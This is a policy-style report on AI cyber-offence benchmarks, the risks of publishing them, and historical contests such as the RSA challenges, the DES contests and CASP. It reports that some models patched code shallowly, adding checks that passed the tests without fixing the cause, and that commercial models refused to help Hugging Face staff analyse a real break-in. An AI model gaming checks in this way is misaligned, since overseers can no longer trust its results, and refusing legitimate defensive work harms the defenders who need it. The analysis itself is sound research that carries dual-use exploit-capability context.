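Some security companies report much faster progress than the academic experiments, but with less detail. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, said that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through extra training and human expertise. He called the public tests "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin sells continuous simulated attacks by AI agents, so it benefits if customers think that its agents are strong and that free tests are worthless. The article gives no scores, and the claim can't cover harder tests that came out later, such as ExploitGym. But it agrees with the research that a few weeks of focused work can greatly improve results on short, well-defined tasks.

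*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for another seller, Alias Robotics, where most of the paper's authors work. Successive versions of the company's security models solved 6, then 14, then 25 of 33 Cybench tasks between May 2025 and January 2026. General-purpose models also improved quickly over those months, so it is hard to tell how much the specialised training added.

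Other companies sell practice material. Bugcrowd, the security firm where ExploitBench's co-author David Brumley works, builds training environments for leading AI labs. They cover finding weaknesses, proving that an attacker could trigger them, taking control of the program, repairing it and checking new code for flaws. The benchmark's announcement also advertises this service: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." Bugcrowd therefore earns money when labs want a higher score. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a customer should ask how closely the training environments resemble the test.

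The same question applies to BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, which ranks models on 100 private web targets that BB Arena says "models can't have trained on". In late November 2026 the best model had solved 22 of them. A banner on the same site offers similar targets for AI training. Low scores on the ranking help advertise that product, and if a buyer's score later rises, outsiders will want to know whether the model learned about web security in general or about how BB Arena builds targets.

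TarantuBench-v2 does not separate test material from training material. It consists of 10,000 AI-generated web applications, each with one vulnerability, and its developer offers them openly for both uses. The developer has an interest in people adopting it, but acknowledges that there was no money to check whether training on it improves scores elsewhere, and that a model trained mainly on it might learn the benchmark's version of security instead of the real thing.

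### Three releases compared

Suppose three benchmarks are published in full, including their graders: one with 40 competition tasks, like Cybench, one with 898 exploit tasks, like ExploitGym, and one with 10,000 generated web applications, like TarantuBench. A trailing developer wants to train a model on successful runs and keeps at most two per task, as Zhuo and colleagues did, so that easy tasks don't dominate the training data.

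TarantuBench's applications use about 2,400 distinct combinations of techniques, so it is safer to count 2,400 tasks than 10,000. The shares of tasks that the developer's model can solve at the start are assumptions.

| Release | Distinct tasks | Solved at the start | Runs at the start | Most runs the set can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 competition tasks | 40 | 25% | 20 | 80 |
| 898 exploit tasks | 898 | 5% | 90 | 1,796 |
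| 10,000 web applications | 2,400 | 50% | 2,400 | 4,800 |

Zhuo and colleagues got a gain of about ten points from 486 runs. The 40 tasks can't supply a fifth as many runs, even if the model solves all of them. Publishing the tasks therefore mostly spoils them as a test and does little to improve an attacker.

The 898 exploit tasks supply few runs at first, because a weak model fails nearly all of them. They supply more as the model improves, and more than 486 once it solves 27% of the tasks. Xiaomi's Pro model, which solves 17.8%, could already produce about 320. A hard benchmark is therefore poor practice material for a beginner but good for a developer one or two years behind the leaders, who was the main concern in the earlier example.

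The web applications supply by far the most runs, starting on the first day. But counting runs treats them all as equally useful, and a model probably learns less from each run on a web application. Every application has a single planted weakness, and none has the layers of protection found in a browser. A model that solves nearly all of them has little left to learn from them and may still be unable to exploit Chrome.

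### Does withholding one set change anything?

Many builders answer that others can now generate such tasks easily, so keeping one set private achieves little. Much evidence supports them. Zhuo and colleagues' program prepares a competition task in half a second on average, compared with up to an hour for an expert. According to Xiaomi, Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which automatically tests open-source programs, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed weaknesses. The 920 tasks in *CyberGym-E2E* come from a largely automatic process designed to incorporate future vulnerabilities too. Xiaomi has released about 1,000 of its own security tasks with graders, and training on them raised a small model's score from 31.3% to 47.0% on an internal test of the same kind.

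All of this material was easy to produce because contestants and teachers had already written the competition tasks and OSS-Fuzz had already found the crashes. Xiaomi says that no other type of security task exists in such numbers. Nobody has a comparable stock of working exploits against well-protected software, and a crash doesn't automatically turn into one. Bugcrowd says that the hard part of its business is choosing tasks, building graders that models can't cheat and producing clean examples to learn from. Bugcrowd has an interest in saying this because it sells those things, but AI labs are paying for them, which they would have less reason to do if they could quickly generate equally good tasks themselves.

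The argument also assumes that whoever would use the release is able and willing to make a replacement. That is reasonable for an AI company, but a criminal group that can download a finished benchmark in an hour may never build one itself. And if every builder publishes on the reasoning that one more set makes no difference, the total practice material still grows, because each set covers a few kinds of weakness that the others lack.

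So the argument holds for short competition tasks, simple web applications and crashes in open-source programs, but is much weaker for full exploits and long attacks across a network. The 10,000 web applications are the largest of the three releases but among the easiest to replace, because one developer generated them on a limited budget. The 898 exploit tasks would probably take the longest to replace.

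A builder can estimate this by asking how long a trailing company would need to make something equivalent. If the company would make a replacement anyway, the release can't save it more time than that. In the university group's example, defenders gained 1.2 months from the warning, so publishing the 300 tasks breaks even if the company could replace them in 1.2 months. The group needs a one-month margin because three others could also publish, so the company would have to be able to replace the tasks in 0.2 months, about six days. Six days is believable for competition tasks, but not for 300 working exploit tasks with reliable graders.

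## Choosing what the score is for: measurement, warning or shared target

The university group counted only one benefit of publishing in its calculation, the extra warning that defenders get from watching the scores rise. Supporters of target benchmarks think there is another, because developers' work to raise a score can itself make software safer. Whether it does depends on what the score rewards, which varies widely among existing benchmarks.

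### A score that should stay at zero

CatastropheBench, a zero-day test built by the security company ZeroPath, is the clearest example of a warning benchmark. In *CatastropheBench*, Lunetta, Karger and Valentine (2026) call it "a smoke detector, not a scoreboard". The test covers the current versions of seven programs. For full credit, an attack must work on one build of a program and then, unchanged, on a second build the agent never saw, which rules out attacks that depend on a quirk of one installation. After a success, Valentine wants the operator to stop testing, confirm the result, keep the attack secret and warn the program's maintainers. If the operator is an AI company testing a new model, Valentine also wants it to halt the model's release.

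In the first run, which Valentine's company published on 27 July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored zero. Each made 19 attempts, apparently one for each of the seven current programs and one for each of twelve versions from 2010 and 2015. These zeros are limited evidence that the models lack the skill. Claude refused the task in ten of its attempts, so only nine tested its skill. GPT-5.6's result doesn't rule out some ability either, since a model that succeeds 15% of the time would still fail 19 times in a row about once in twenty.

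The failures on old software are harder to explain. Lunetta and colleagues included this software partly to show that the test could register a success, since researchers have had more than a decade to find its weaknesses. Two deliberately vulnerable practice programs confirmed that the grader works. But if models fail even against software from 2010, the benchmark's warning may come too late to be much use. The agents also used only their makers' standard scaffolds, while a determined attacker would put in more effort.

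Nobody appears to have published a later run, so the official score was still zero in early December 2026. Outside the benchmark, the event it is meant to detect has already happened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model found a previously unknown weakness in a widely used open-source database and used it to run code on the server. The attack worked on the latest release. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model built. One ran code through the Chrome browser after a single click, and another ran code on Linux machines without any action by the user.

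A warning benchmark is therefore useful only if somebody with early access runs it on every new model. It also needs upkeep. ZeroPath keeps each set of programs fixed so that results stay comparable, but once someone publishes a weakness in one of those versions, a success no longer proves that the model discovered the weakness itself. The company plans to release a new set when this happens, so a funder should budget for several years of work.

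### A score that shows how far a model gets

ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the vulnerable program and the published fix, then has to build an exploit (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The grader automatically checks for 16 capabilities, grouped into five levels, the highest of which is full control of V8.

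Every model tested could trigger the weaknesses. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and models released after it made progress towards an exploit within V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage from a faulty web page. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview regularly escaped the sandbox, and it gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. One other model gained full control, in two cases, using a proprietary scaffold. A pass-or-fail test would have given every other model a zero. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so close to saturation that they could hide a large difference in exploit-writing. ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed that difference.

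The builder of a measurement benchmark cannot stop companies from treating it as a target. Bugcrowd already sells training environments for the skills that ExploitBench measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% on 1 September, little more than three months after Anthropic published its results. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a private set from 20 more recent V8 weaknesses. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, Astra succeeded on nearly 40% of that set and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 12%. The newer weaknesses may have been harder, but the perfect public score was clearly a poor measure of how much the model could still improve.

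### Scores that also count repairs

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 weaknesses from 25 open-source systems whose owners pay outsiders to report security problems. These payments, called bug bounties, ranged from $10 to $30,485. The benchmark tests whether an agent can find a weakness, exploit a known one or repair it.

One of the systems, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers. Its code let one customer delete another's project because it never checked who owned the project. In the exploit task, the agent reads a report of the problem and has to delete someone else's project. In the repair task, the agent has to add the missing check. The grader then tests whether the attack fails and whether customers can still log in, register and manage their own projects.

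Two commercial coding agents repaired weaknesses more often than they exploited them. OpenAI's Codex repaired 90% of the weaknesses and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The three agents that Zhang, Ji and colleagues built themselves had more similar scores on the two tasks. Finding weaknesses without help was much harder. Across all the agents, the completed repairs were worth $47,821 in bounties and the discoveries $5,855.

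*CyberGym-E2E* combines these steps in a single task, in which the agent has to find a weakness, produce an input that crashes the program and then repair the program. The grader checks that the crash no longer happens and that the program passes its developers' tests. The agent never has to take control of the program, so the benchmark offers less practice in writing exploits than ExploitBench does. In the latest published results, GPT-5.4 completed the whole sequence on 65.9% of the 920 tasks. When it was given the crash and only had to repair the program, it succeeded on 87.1%.

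### The argument for a shared target

No single founding text argues for publishing a security benchmark so that everyone will try to raise their scores. The argument can be put together from claims that different people make:

1. Everyone can use a benchmark without using it up, so one builder can serve the whole field.
2. A shared test makes results comparable and progress visible.
3. Developers work to win contests that outsiders can follow, so whoever chooses the contest influences what they improve.
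4. Finding weaknesses and fixing them draw on much the same skill, so developers who chase the score also improve defence.
5. Defenders who can use that skill before attackers do are better off.

If all five claims are true, a well-chosen target makes software safer. The claim about comparability is the least controversial. Anthropic valued outside tests for their comparability when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help defenders. The other four claims need more support.

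### Who pays for something everyone can use?

Economists call something a public good, as with street lighting, if one person's use leaves no less for others and the provider can't keep anyone from using it. The term does not imply that the thing benefits the public. A benchmark that anyone can download fits the definition fairly well.

Public goods tend to attract too little money. Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million to build and is worth $200,000 to each of 20 organisations. Its total value is $4 million, but no organisation has reason to pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to do so. *Race to the Top*, a forum post about benchmarks for AI safety in general, expects this shortage and recommends prizes and permanent organisations to maintain the benchmarks. BountyBench's history fits this account. Its builders describe adding each task as highly labour-intensive,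 and Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

Exploit tests are less clearly short of money. ZeroPath sells software that finds and fixes weaknesses, and Bugcrowd sells training environments, so a prominent benchmark also advertises their products. Repair tests probably need a donor more, because the builder must check that the repaired program still does its job. CyberGym-E2E started with about 1,400 old weaknesses that had clean repairs and ended with 615 tasks in its first version. It lost most of the rest because its AI agent could not get suitable tests of the program working or because an expert rejected them.

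The claim that nobody uses up a benchmark also has two problems. If the builder can't exclude anyone, attackers can use the benchmark too. And after one developer trains on the tasks, others can still train on them, but the tasks may no longer be a reliable measurement for anyone. OpenAI's worry about contamination in ExploitBench is an example. A builder who wants both a target and a measurement therefore needs a separate set of tasks for each.

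### Can the choice of contest steer developers?

Some builders openly hope that their benchmarks will speed up AI progress. Terminal-Bench's team says that its first benchmark drove progress in AI agents for software engineering, though the agents might have improved as quickly without it. The team has published a second benchmark to "drive the development" of agents that can help scientists. *Patching Bench*, a personal blog post written with AI help, applies the idea to security by proposing a public contest for repairs. It argues that AI companies work hard on any score that looks competitive, but offers no evidence that such a contest would change their priorities.

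Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 offers better support. The company wanted to improve repairs but had to improvise a way to measure them, so it asked Claude to compare its own repairs with human-written ones. Claude judged 15% of its repairs equivalent to the human ones. That figure could be too low, since a problem often has several good fixes. Anthropic said it would like more outside tests of defensive skills. A good public repair test would have given a team that already wanted to help defenders a better target.

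A company whose customers want something else would be harder to redirect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find and confirm exploitable weaknesses because security teams pay for that. A contest can probably change which part of the work gets extra attention, but it is unlikely to outweigh demand from a large market.

### Are finding and fixing the same skill?

Anthropic's experience suggests that attackers and defenders share the skill of finding weaknesses. The company trained Sonnet 4.5 for defensive work, but the model also became much better at capture-the-flag tasks. On a single try, it found new weaknesses in 5% of the CyberGym projects, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. Other improvements in the model may account for part of the gain.

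Repairing weaknesses seems more separate from attacking them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, an October 2026 study, tested three AI systems on attacking and repairing the same 209 publicly known weaknesses.

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex used the same scaffold, but GPT-5.5 carried out 40 more successful attacks and made only three more successful repairs. This suggests that attacking and repairing are different skills.

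The same researchers tested seven systems in five software environments whose weaknesses had no public explanation or fix. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The system with the best repair score, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.3, was also nearly the best attacker. But another, using the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max, scored 0.53 for attack and zero for repair, and the correlation between the two scores across all seven systems works out at about −0.2. With so few systems and different scoring rules for the two tasks, the negative sign means little. Still, the results don't support the idea that a better attacker is automatically a better defender.

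The high repair scores in other benchmarks may also be too high. In a further experiment, an attacking agent could study the defender's repair and try again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That figure overstates how easy it was to get around the repairs, because the defender also lost if its change broke the program. The rounds were also not independent, since the same agents continued from one to the next. In separate checks after the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 cases (18%), although some of those repairs were unfinished.

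*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, reports similar problems. The researchers asked two leading models to repair six serious weaknesses and rarely got a complete repair. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. CyberGym-E2E also reports a few shallow repairs of this kind, which its grader counts as successes. A repair score near 90% may therefore mean only that the model can stop one known attack.

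### Do defenders have to learn to attack?

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that better repair tools are not enough. Terry Yue Zhuo also led the training experiments on capture-the-flag tasks. Their argument starts with the cost of labour. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they have mostly gone after valuable targets or used the same simple attack on everybody. If breaking into a small firm would bring a criminal $2,000, a specialist whose time costs $5,000 would lose money even by succeeding. An AI agent that costs $2 per attempt would make a profit if it succeeded more than once in a thousand tries.

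Zhuo and his co-authors argue that companies can't prevent this by restricting their own models. Criminals can download an open model, remove its safety training and run it unmonitored. Defenders therefore need agents that attack their own systems first, to learn which weaknesses a criminal would use. They call for benchmarks that cover an entire attack, and for developers to train agents in cyber ranges, where a grader can check whether an exploit worked. They are thus openly asking developers to optimize for offensive skills.

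But it also asks for strict containment. Developers would test each version of an attacking agent and use the results to decide who may use it and where. The agent would stay inside audited ranges that are cut off from the internet and that record everything it does. Its discoveries would help train separate agents that only find and repair weaknesses, and the public would get only those defensive agents.

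The paper therefore supports a shared target among supervised laboratories more than a public download, because anyone who downloads a full benchmark can use the range without an auditor. The plan also requires attack and repair skills to be separable, so that the public agents don't inherit the dangerous ones. The case for an exploit-only target instead depends on attack training making a model better at repair. The October study suggests that the skills are partly separable. But if both depend on finding weaknesses, even a "defensive-only" agent that finds them would be useful to an attacker.

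The "Alternative Views" section discusses several ways the argument could fail. Criminals might not adopt unreliable AI agents, but Zhuo and his co-authors reply that the first phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money. AI progress might stall, but they think current systems already strain defences. They also concede that good attack data is scarce and that agents may struggle with specialised tools. Progress has since weakened that objection. The best CyberGym result they listed in February was 28.9%, and Xiaomi's models now score about 95%.

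Their answer on misuse is less convincing. They admit that keeping an expert hacking agent away from criminals would be even harder than building one, and suggest limiting access to authorised users. Yet they argue earlier that access controls fail once models become widely available, because models leak and others can copy them. Audited ranges may delay that failure, but the delay only helps if defenders use the extra time.

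### Who benefits from a head start?

Defenders sometimes use a head start very well. Valentine's company cites a report by Mozilla that a single AI model found 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. Firefox can update itself, so even a small charity with no security staff gets the fixes. The company also credits AI companies' programmes for finding and privately reporting weaknesses with preventing a sharp rise in incidents so far.

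Finding weaknesses can also create repair work faster than people can finish it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost of OpenAI's 948 working Linux exploits at about $1,280 each, or $1.2 million in total. That excludes the cost of writing, checking and distributing the repairs, much of which falls to maintainers and the companies that package Linux.

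Publishing a repair creates a new danger, because attackers can learn from it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large share of real-world harm to weaknesses that are already public but not yet repaired on every machine. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox repairs. It also built eight for the core of Windows, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. Organisations often take much longer to install a repair, because they have to test it first and may need to shut systems down.

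Suppose one office installs updates monthly and another daily, and repairs come out at random times. The table shows how long each office is exposed on average, from when attackers have a working exploit to when the office installs the repair.

| Time attackers need to build the exploit | Monthly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.3 days | None |
| 6 hours | 14.8 days | 7 hours |

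Faster exploit-writing more than triples the monthly office's exposure but adds only a few hours to the daily office's. If AI also produces more repairs, the monthly office is exposed in this way more often. It would gain more from help with updates than from a model that finds more weaknesses.

Some defenders can't use the best models. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this would also block some legitimate defensive work. Lunetta and colleagues report that when staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in, commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, so they used an open Chinese model. A school or a small clinic would find it much harder to work around such a refusal.

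The limits are reasonable, since the same abilities would help criminals. But they mean that only some defenders get a head start when a model's score rises. The makers of large, automatically updated programs gain first and pass much of the benefit on to their users. Organisations that run old or customised software may face faster attacks without getting any of that benefit.

### When a shared target makes sense

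The argument for a shared target holds under four conditions. The score should reward repairs that survive new attacks, and current models should still have plenty of room to improve at making them. The tasks should give attackers little that they couldn't soon produce themselves. Somebody also has to use the better models to make repairs and install them, including for organisations that have no security team.

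| Condition | ExploitBench | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards lasting repairs | No | Partly |
| Leaves room to improve at repair | Does not test it | Very little |
| Gives attackers little | No | Mostly |
| Leads to installed repairs | Not by itself | Not by itself |

ExploitBench is a poor shared target because the agent receives the patch at the start and earns nothing for improving it, while each additional point is for progress towards controlling a browser engine. Working exploits of that kind are also the hardest practice material to replace. The benchmark is still valuable as a measurement, because people who manage computers can use the scores to judge how urgently they need to install a published patch.

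CyberGym-E2E is much closer to a good target. It uses old software weaknesses that have already been repaired, a largely automatic process can add more, and the agent only has to cause a crash. But its score now gives developers less reason to work on repair than the design suggests. GPT-5.4 found and triggered a weakness in 67.9% of the tasks and completed every step in 65.9%, so 32 of the 34 points still to be gained depend on finding and triggering more weaknesses, and only two on repairing them. A company that tries to raise its score today would mostly train its model to find weaknesses, a skill attackers also want.

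The builders could fix this by making the repair-only version the shared target and using the full version only for measurement. They would also need a stricter grader that tries several new attacks on each repair and rejects repairs that stop only the original crash. GPT-5.4's 87.1% would probably fall considerably under this grader, and developers could then raise their scores only by making repairs that also stop new attacks.

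## Checking the argument against earlier tests that were published to be solved

Even a repair benchmark with a strict grader would rest on the uncertain assumption that developers who try to raise their scores will make other people safer. People in other fields made similar assumptions decades ago when they published problems for strangers to solve. Enough time has passed to judge the results, but the famous cases make such contests look more successful than they are overall, because contests that nobody entered are rarely written about.

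### The RSA numbers

RSA is an encryption method that relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. The product is public, and anyone who can factor it into those primes can read messages meant for the key's owner. In 1991 RSA Laboratories, part of the company that sold the method, published a list of such products and offered cash prizes, open to anyone, for factoring some of them. The company wanted to know how large a number had to be to keep a message safe.

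The grading was close to perfect. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains, anyone can check an answer by division. The numbers protected no real messages. The company destroyed the hard drive on which it had generated the later numbers, so there was no answer key to leak for those.

| Size of the number | Date of the record | Computing work |
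|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | December 2009 | 2,000 core-years |
| 829 bits | 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13 GPU-years |
| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is the same for a graphics processor, the type of chip AI companies use. The older figures come from Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* and *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

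Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set the 862-bit record with help from the company's Devin coding agents, which adapted an open-source factoring program to GPUs and tuned it. The algorithm was decades old, but *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's summary of Lu's account, says he made the longest step about ten times cheaper than it was with the best previous public method. The whole computation cost the equivalent of about $414,000.

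Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number with Claude, using otherwise idle GPUs. Weis (2026) published the two primes in *RSA-896*, which are enough to prove the result. Eisele (2026) says in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the factorization took ten days.

Records like these also tell users about keys that nobody has broken yet, because mathematicians know roughly how the work grows. For a number *n*, it increases approximately as

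exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years. At Lu's price per GPU, that would cost very roughly $30 million, which many governments could afford. A 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as the current record, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* gives the same figure. The formula doesn't account for better methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two such improvements in November, though neither threatens 2048-bit keys.

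Users have responded unevenly. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) looked through old web browsers and found that Netscape began to trust a 512-bit key for secure websites in March 1999. A team factored a 512-bit challenge number later that year, but Netscape kept the key until 2002. By contrast, websites stopped using 1024-bit keys more than a decade ago, though still nobody has publicly factored one. In that case people acted on the trend without waiting for a break, which is what anyone who builds a warning hopes for.

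Some email companies have been much slower. *Resend Moves DKIM to 2048-Bit Keys; Existing Domains Need DNS* (Touil, 2026) reports that one of them, Resend, plans to replace the 1024-bit keys it uses to sign messages but has not set a date. Resend decided this after an advisory from the US National Security Agency, so the September records may not have influenced the decision.

The challenge also helped attackers, since a program that factors a challenge number can factor any real key of the same size. McPherrin used an existing open-source program to break the old Netscape key on his desktop computer. An exploit benchmark has the same problem, and it is worse. Owners of short keys can at least look up what key length is safe, but nobody can calculate from a model's ExploitGym score how long a particular hospital's software will remain secure.

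### The DES contests

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's approved cipher for unclassified data from 1977. Its keys are 56 bits long, so trying every key takes at most 2^56 attempts, about 72 quadrillion. RSA Laboratories wanted to show that 56-bit keys were no longer long enough. From January 1997 it posted encrypted messages and offered prizes to whoever could read them first.

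| Date solved | Time taken | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | 96 days | Thousands of volunteers' computers |
| February 1998 | 39 days | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers |
| July 1998 | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine |
| January 1999 | 22 hours 15 minutes | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built the machine for less than $250,000. In its announcement, EFF said it wanted to disprove US officials' claim that breaking one message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying a quarter of the possible keys, compared with the half it would need on average.

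This result changed official advice. After the first contest, NIST, the US standards agency, had said that DES was still adequate for many uses. NIST's *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) cites the machine's price and the 56 hours it took, and states that the agency "can no longer support the use of the DES for many applications". NIST told government agencies to start moving to Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times. The notice appeared four days before the 22-hour break, so the last record in the table did not influence it.

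One machine persuaded NIST when thousands of volunteers had not, and Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, gave a likely reason in EFF's announcement. Nobody can hide a vast internet collaboration, so nobody could use one to read real secret messages, but a criminal or a foreign government could run a single machine in secret. This is a reason for benchmark builders to publish what each success cost and what equipment it needed, since a success rate alone would have made the first contest look as alarming as the third.

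The contests deserve less credit for what replaced DES, because NIST had begun work on a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, on 2 January 1997, almost four weeks before the first contest opened. Even clear evidence took years to change the federal standard. NIST (2004) acknowledged that the standard still permitted DES, and NIST's *Announcing Approval of the Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46–3* (2005) ended that almost seven years after EFF's machine won its prize.

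EFF also published the machine's complete design, including its chips and software, so that others could reproduce it. Attackers could read it too, but a bank that worried about this in 1998 could switch to Triple DES, which worked and was already on sale. A hospital that learns today that a model can write browser exploits can only install each update faster, because it has no stronger browser to switch to.

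### Shared tests in speech and search

Speech recognition researchers made shared tests routine, a history traced by Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs attacked speech recognition as a field of impressive demonstrations and little science, and most US funding for it ended. In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, revived it by offering sceptics a test that was hard to fake. Every team would train on the same recordings, and NIST would then score them all on recordings that none of them had heard.

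In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the Stanford statistician David Donoho calls the method the "common task framework". It has three parts: a public set of training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who automatically scores their programs on hidden data. Donoho credits much of machine learning's success to it. Liberman observed that error rates under the method typically fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. If a system gets half the words wrong and the rate falls by a fifth each year, it gets about 16% wrong after five years. Funders can see that their money is producing progress, even though no single year looks like a breakthrough.

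NIST applied the same idea to search engines in 1992 with its Text Retrieval Conference, TREC. Nobody could read hundreds of thousands of documents to find every relevant one, so NIST made the answer key by collecting the top results from all the competing systems and paying people to judge only those. The systems became roughly twice as effective in the first six years. An economic study that NIST commissioned in 2010 estimated that each dollar spent on TREC had brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The estimate fits the public-good argument well, though NIST paid for the study.

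TREC forbids participants from using their results in advertisements. Teams took part anyway because the test data were useful to them and they wanted to learn from each other. So a contest can steer developers without a public race for first place, at least when most of them are researchers.

Some people want to repeat this in security. In *The dam on AI security automation will break*, Joshua Saxe, a security engineer at Meta, points to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that made rapid progress in image recognition possible. He estimates that it cost roughly $0.5 to $0.8 million and counts 1.28 million images for training and 100,000 for testing. He argues that security needs tests and training environments of the same quality, and that defenders must build them before their adversaries do. ImageNet is good evidence that shared data speed up a field, but it doesn't show whether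 attackers or defenders would use the progress first, because image-recognition programs can't break into computer systems.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1994 John Moult and his colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to test how well computers could predict protein shapes.

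CASP runs every two years. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's shape, or soon will, give the organisers the protein's sequence before publishing the shape. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result without knowing which team made which prediction. Contestants cannot train on the answers, which are unpublished and sometimes not yet known.

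The main score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how much of the chain a prediction puts close to its true position. Moult regards a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. Progress on the hardest proteins was slow for two decades. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in 2018, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median of 92.4 in 2020. The company released the program in 2021 and within another year had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, which any biologist can now look up for free. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

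It's hard to say how much of this CASP caused. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of about 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had built up over half a century, and CASP contributed almost none of them. But without a blind test, few biologists would have believed a company that announced it had largely solved such an old problem. The separation of training data from the test is also worth copying. Developers practised on the archive and were tested through CASP, so they could train as much as they liked without spoiling the test.

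A security version of CASP would be harder to run. Maintainers would have to give newly found weaknesses to an organiser before anyone had installed a fix, and criminals and spies would want to steal the organiser's collection. OpenAI's private set of 20 recent V8 weaknesses avoids some of this danger by being small, but OpenAI both set and took that test, which CASP does not allow.

### Machines that attack and repair

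DARPA has run two contests that come much closer to an exploit benchmark. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help. Each had to find weaknesses in a set of programs, prove that it could exploit its rivals' copies and repair its own. A system lost points if its repair broke or slowed a program.

As an unusual precaution, DARPA had new programs written for a stripped-down operating system that nobody used for anything else, so an exploit from the contest would not run on a real computer. The winning system, Mayhem, earned $2 million for a company led by David Brumley, who later co-wrote ExploitBench. The next day Mayhem competed against teams of human experts and finished last. The team that placed third in DARPA's contest released its system's code, and DARPA published the contest programs, which researchers later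 used as a benchmark. The precaution therefore worked, but it made the contest less realistic, because a system that did well on those small programs was still far from doing well on ordinary software.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, dropped that precaution. DARPA's contractors inserted weaknesses into real open-source programs, and teams built systems around commercial language models to find and repair them. A working repair earned up to six points, while proof of a weakness earned up to two. DARPA's results for the August 2025 final give these totals for the seven finalists:

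| Result | Inserted weaknesses | Real, previously unknown weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 |

The average cost was about $152 per task. Anthropic, whose Claude was among the models teams used, saw the contest as one sign that AI had become useful for practical security work. Models have improved so much since then that the totals are a poor guide to what such systems could do now.

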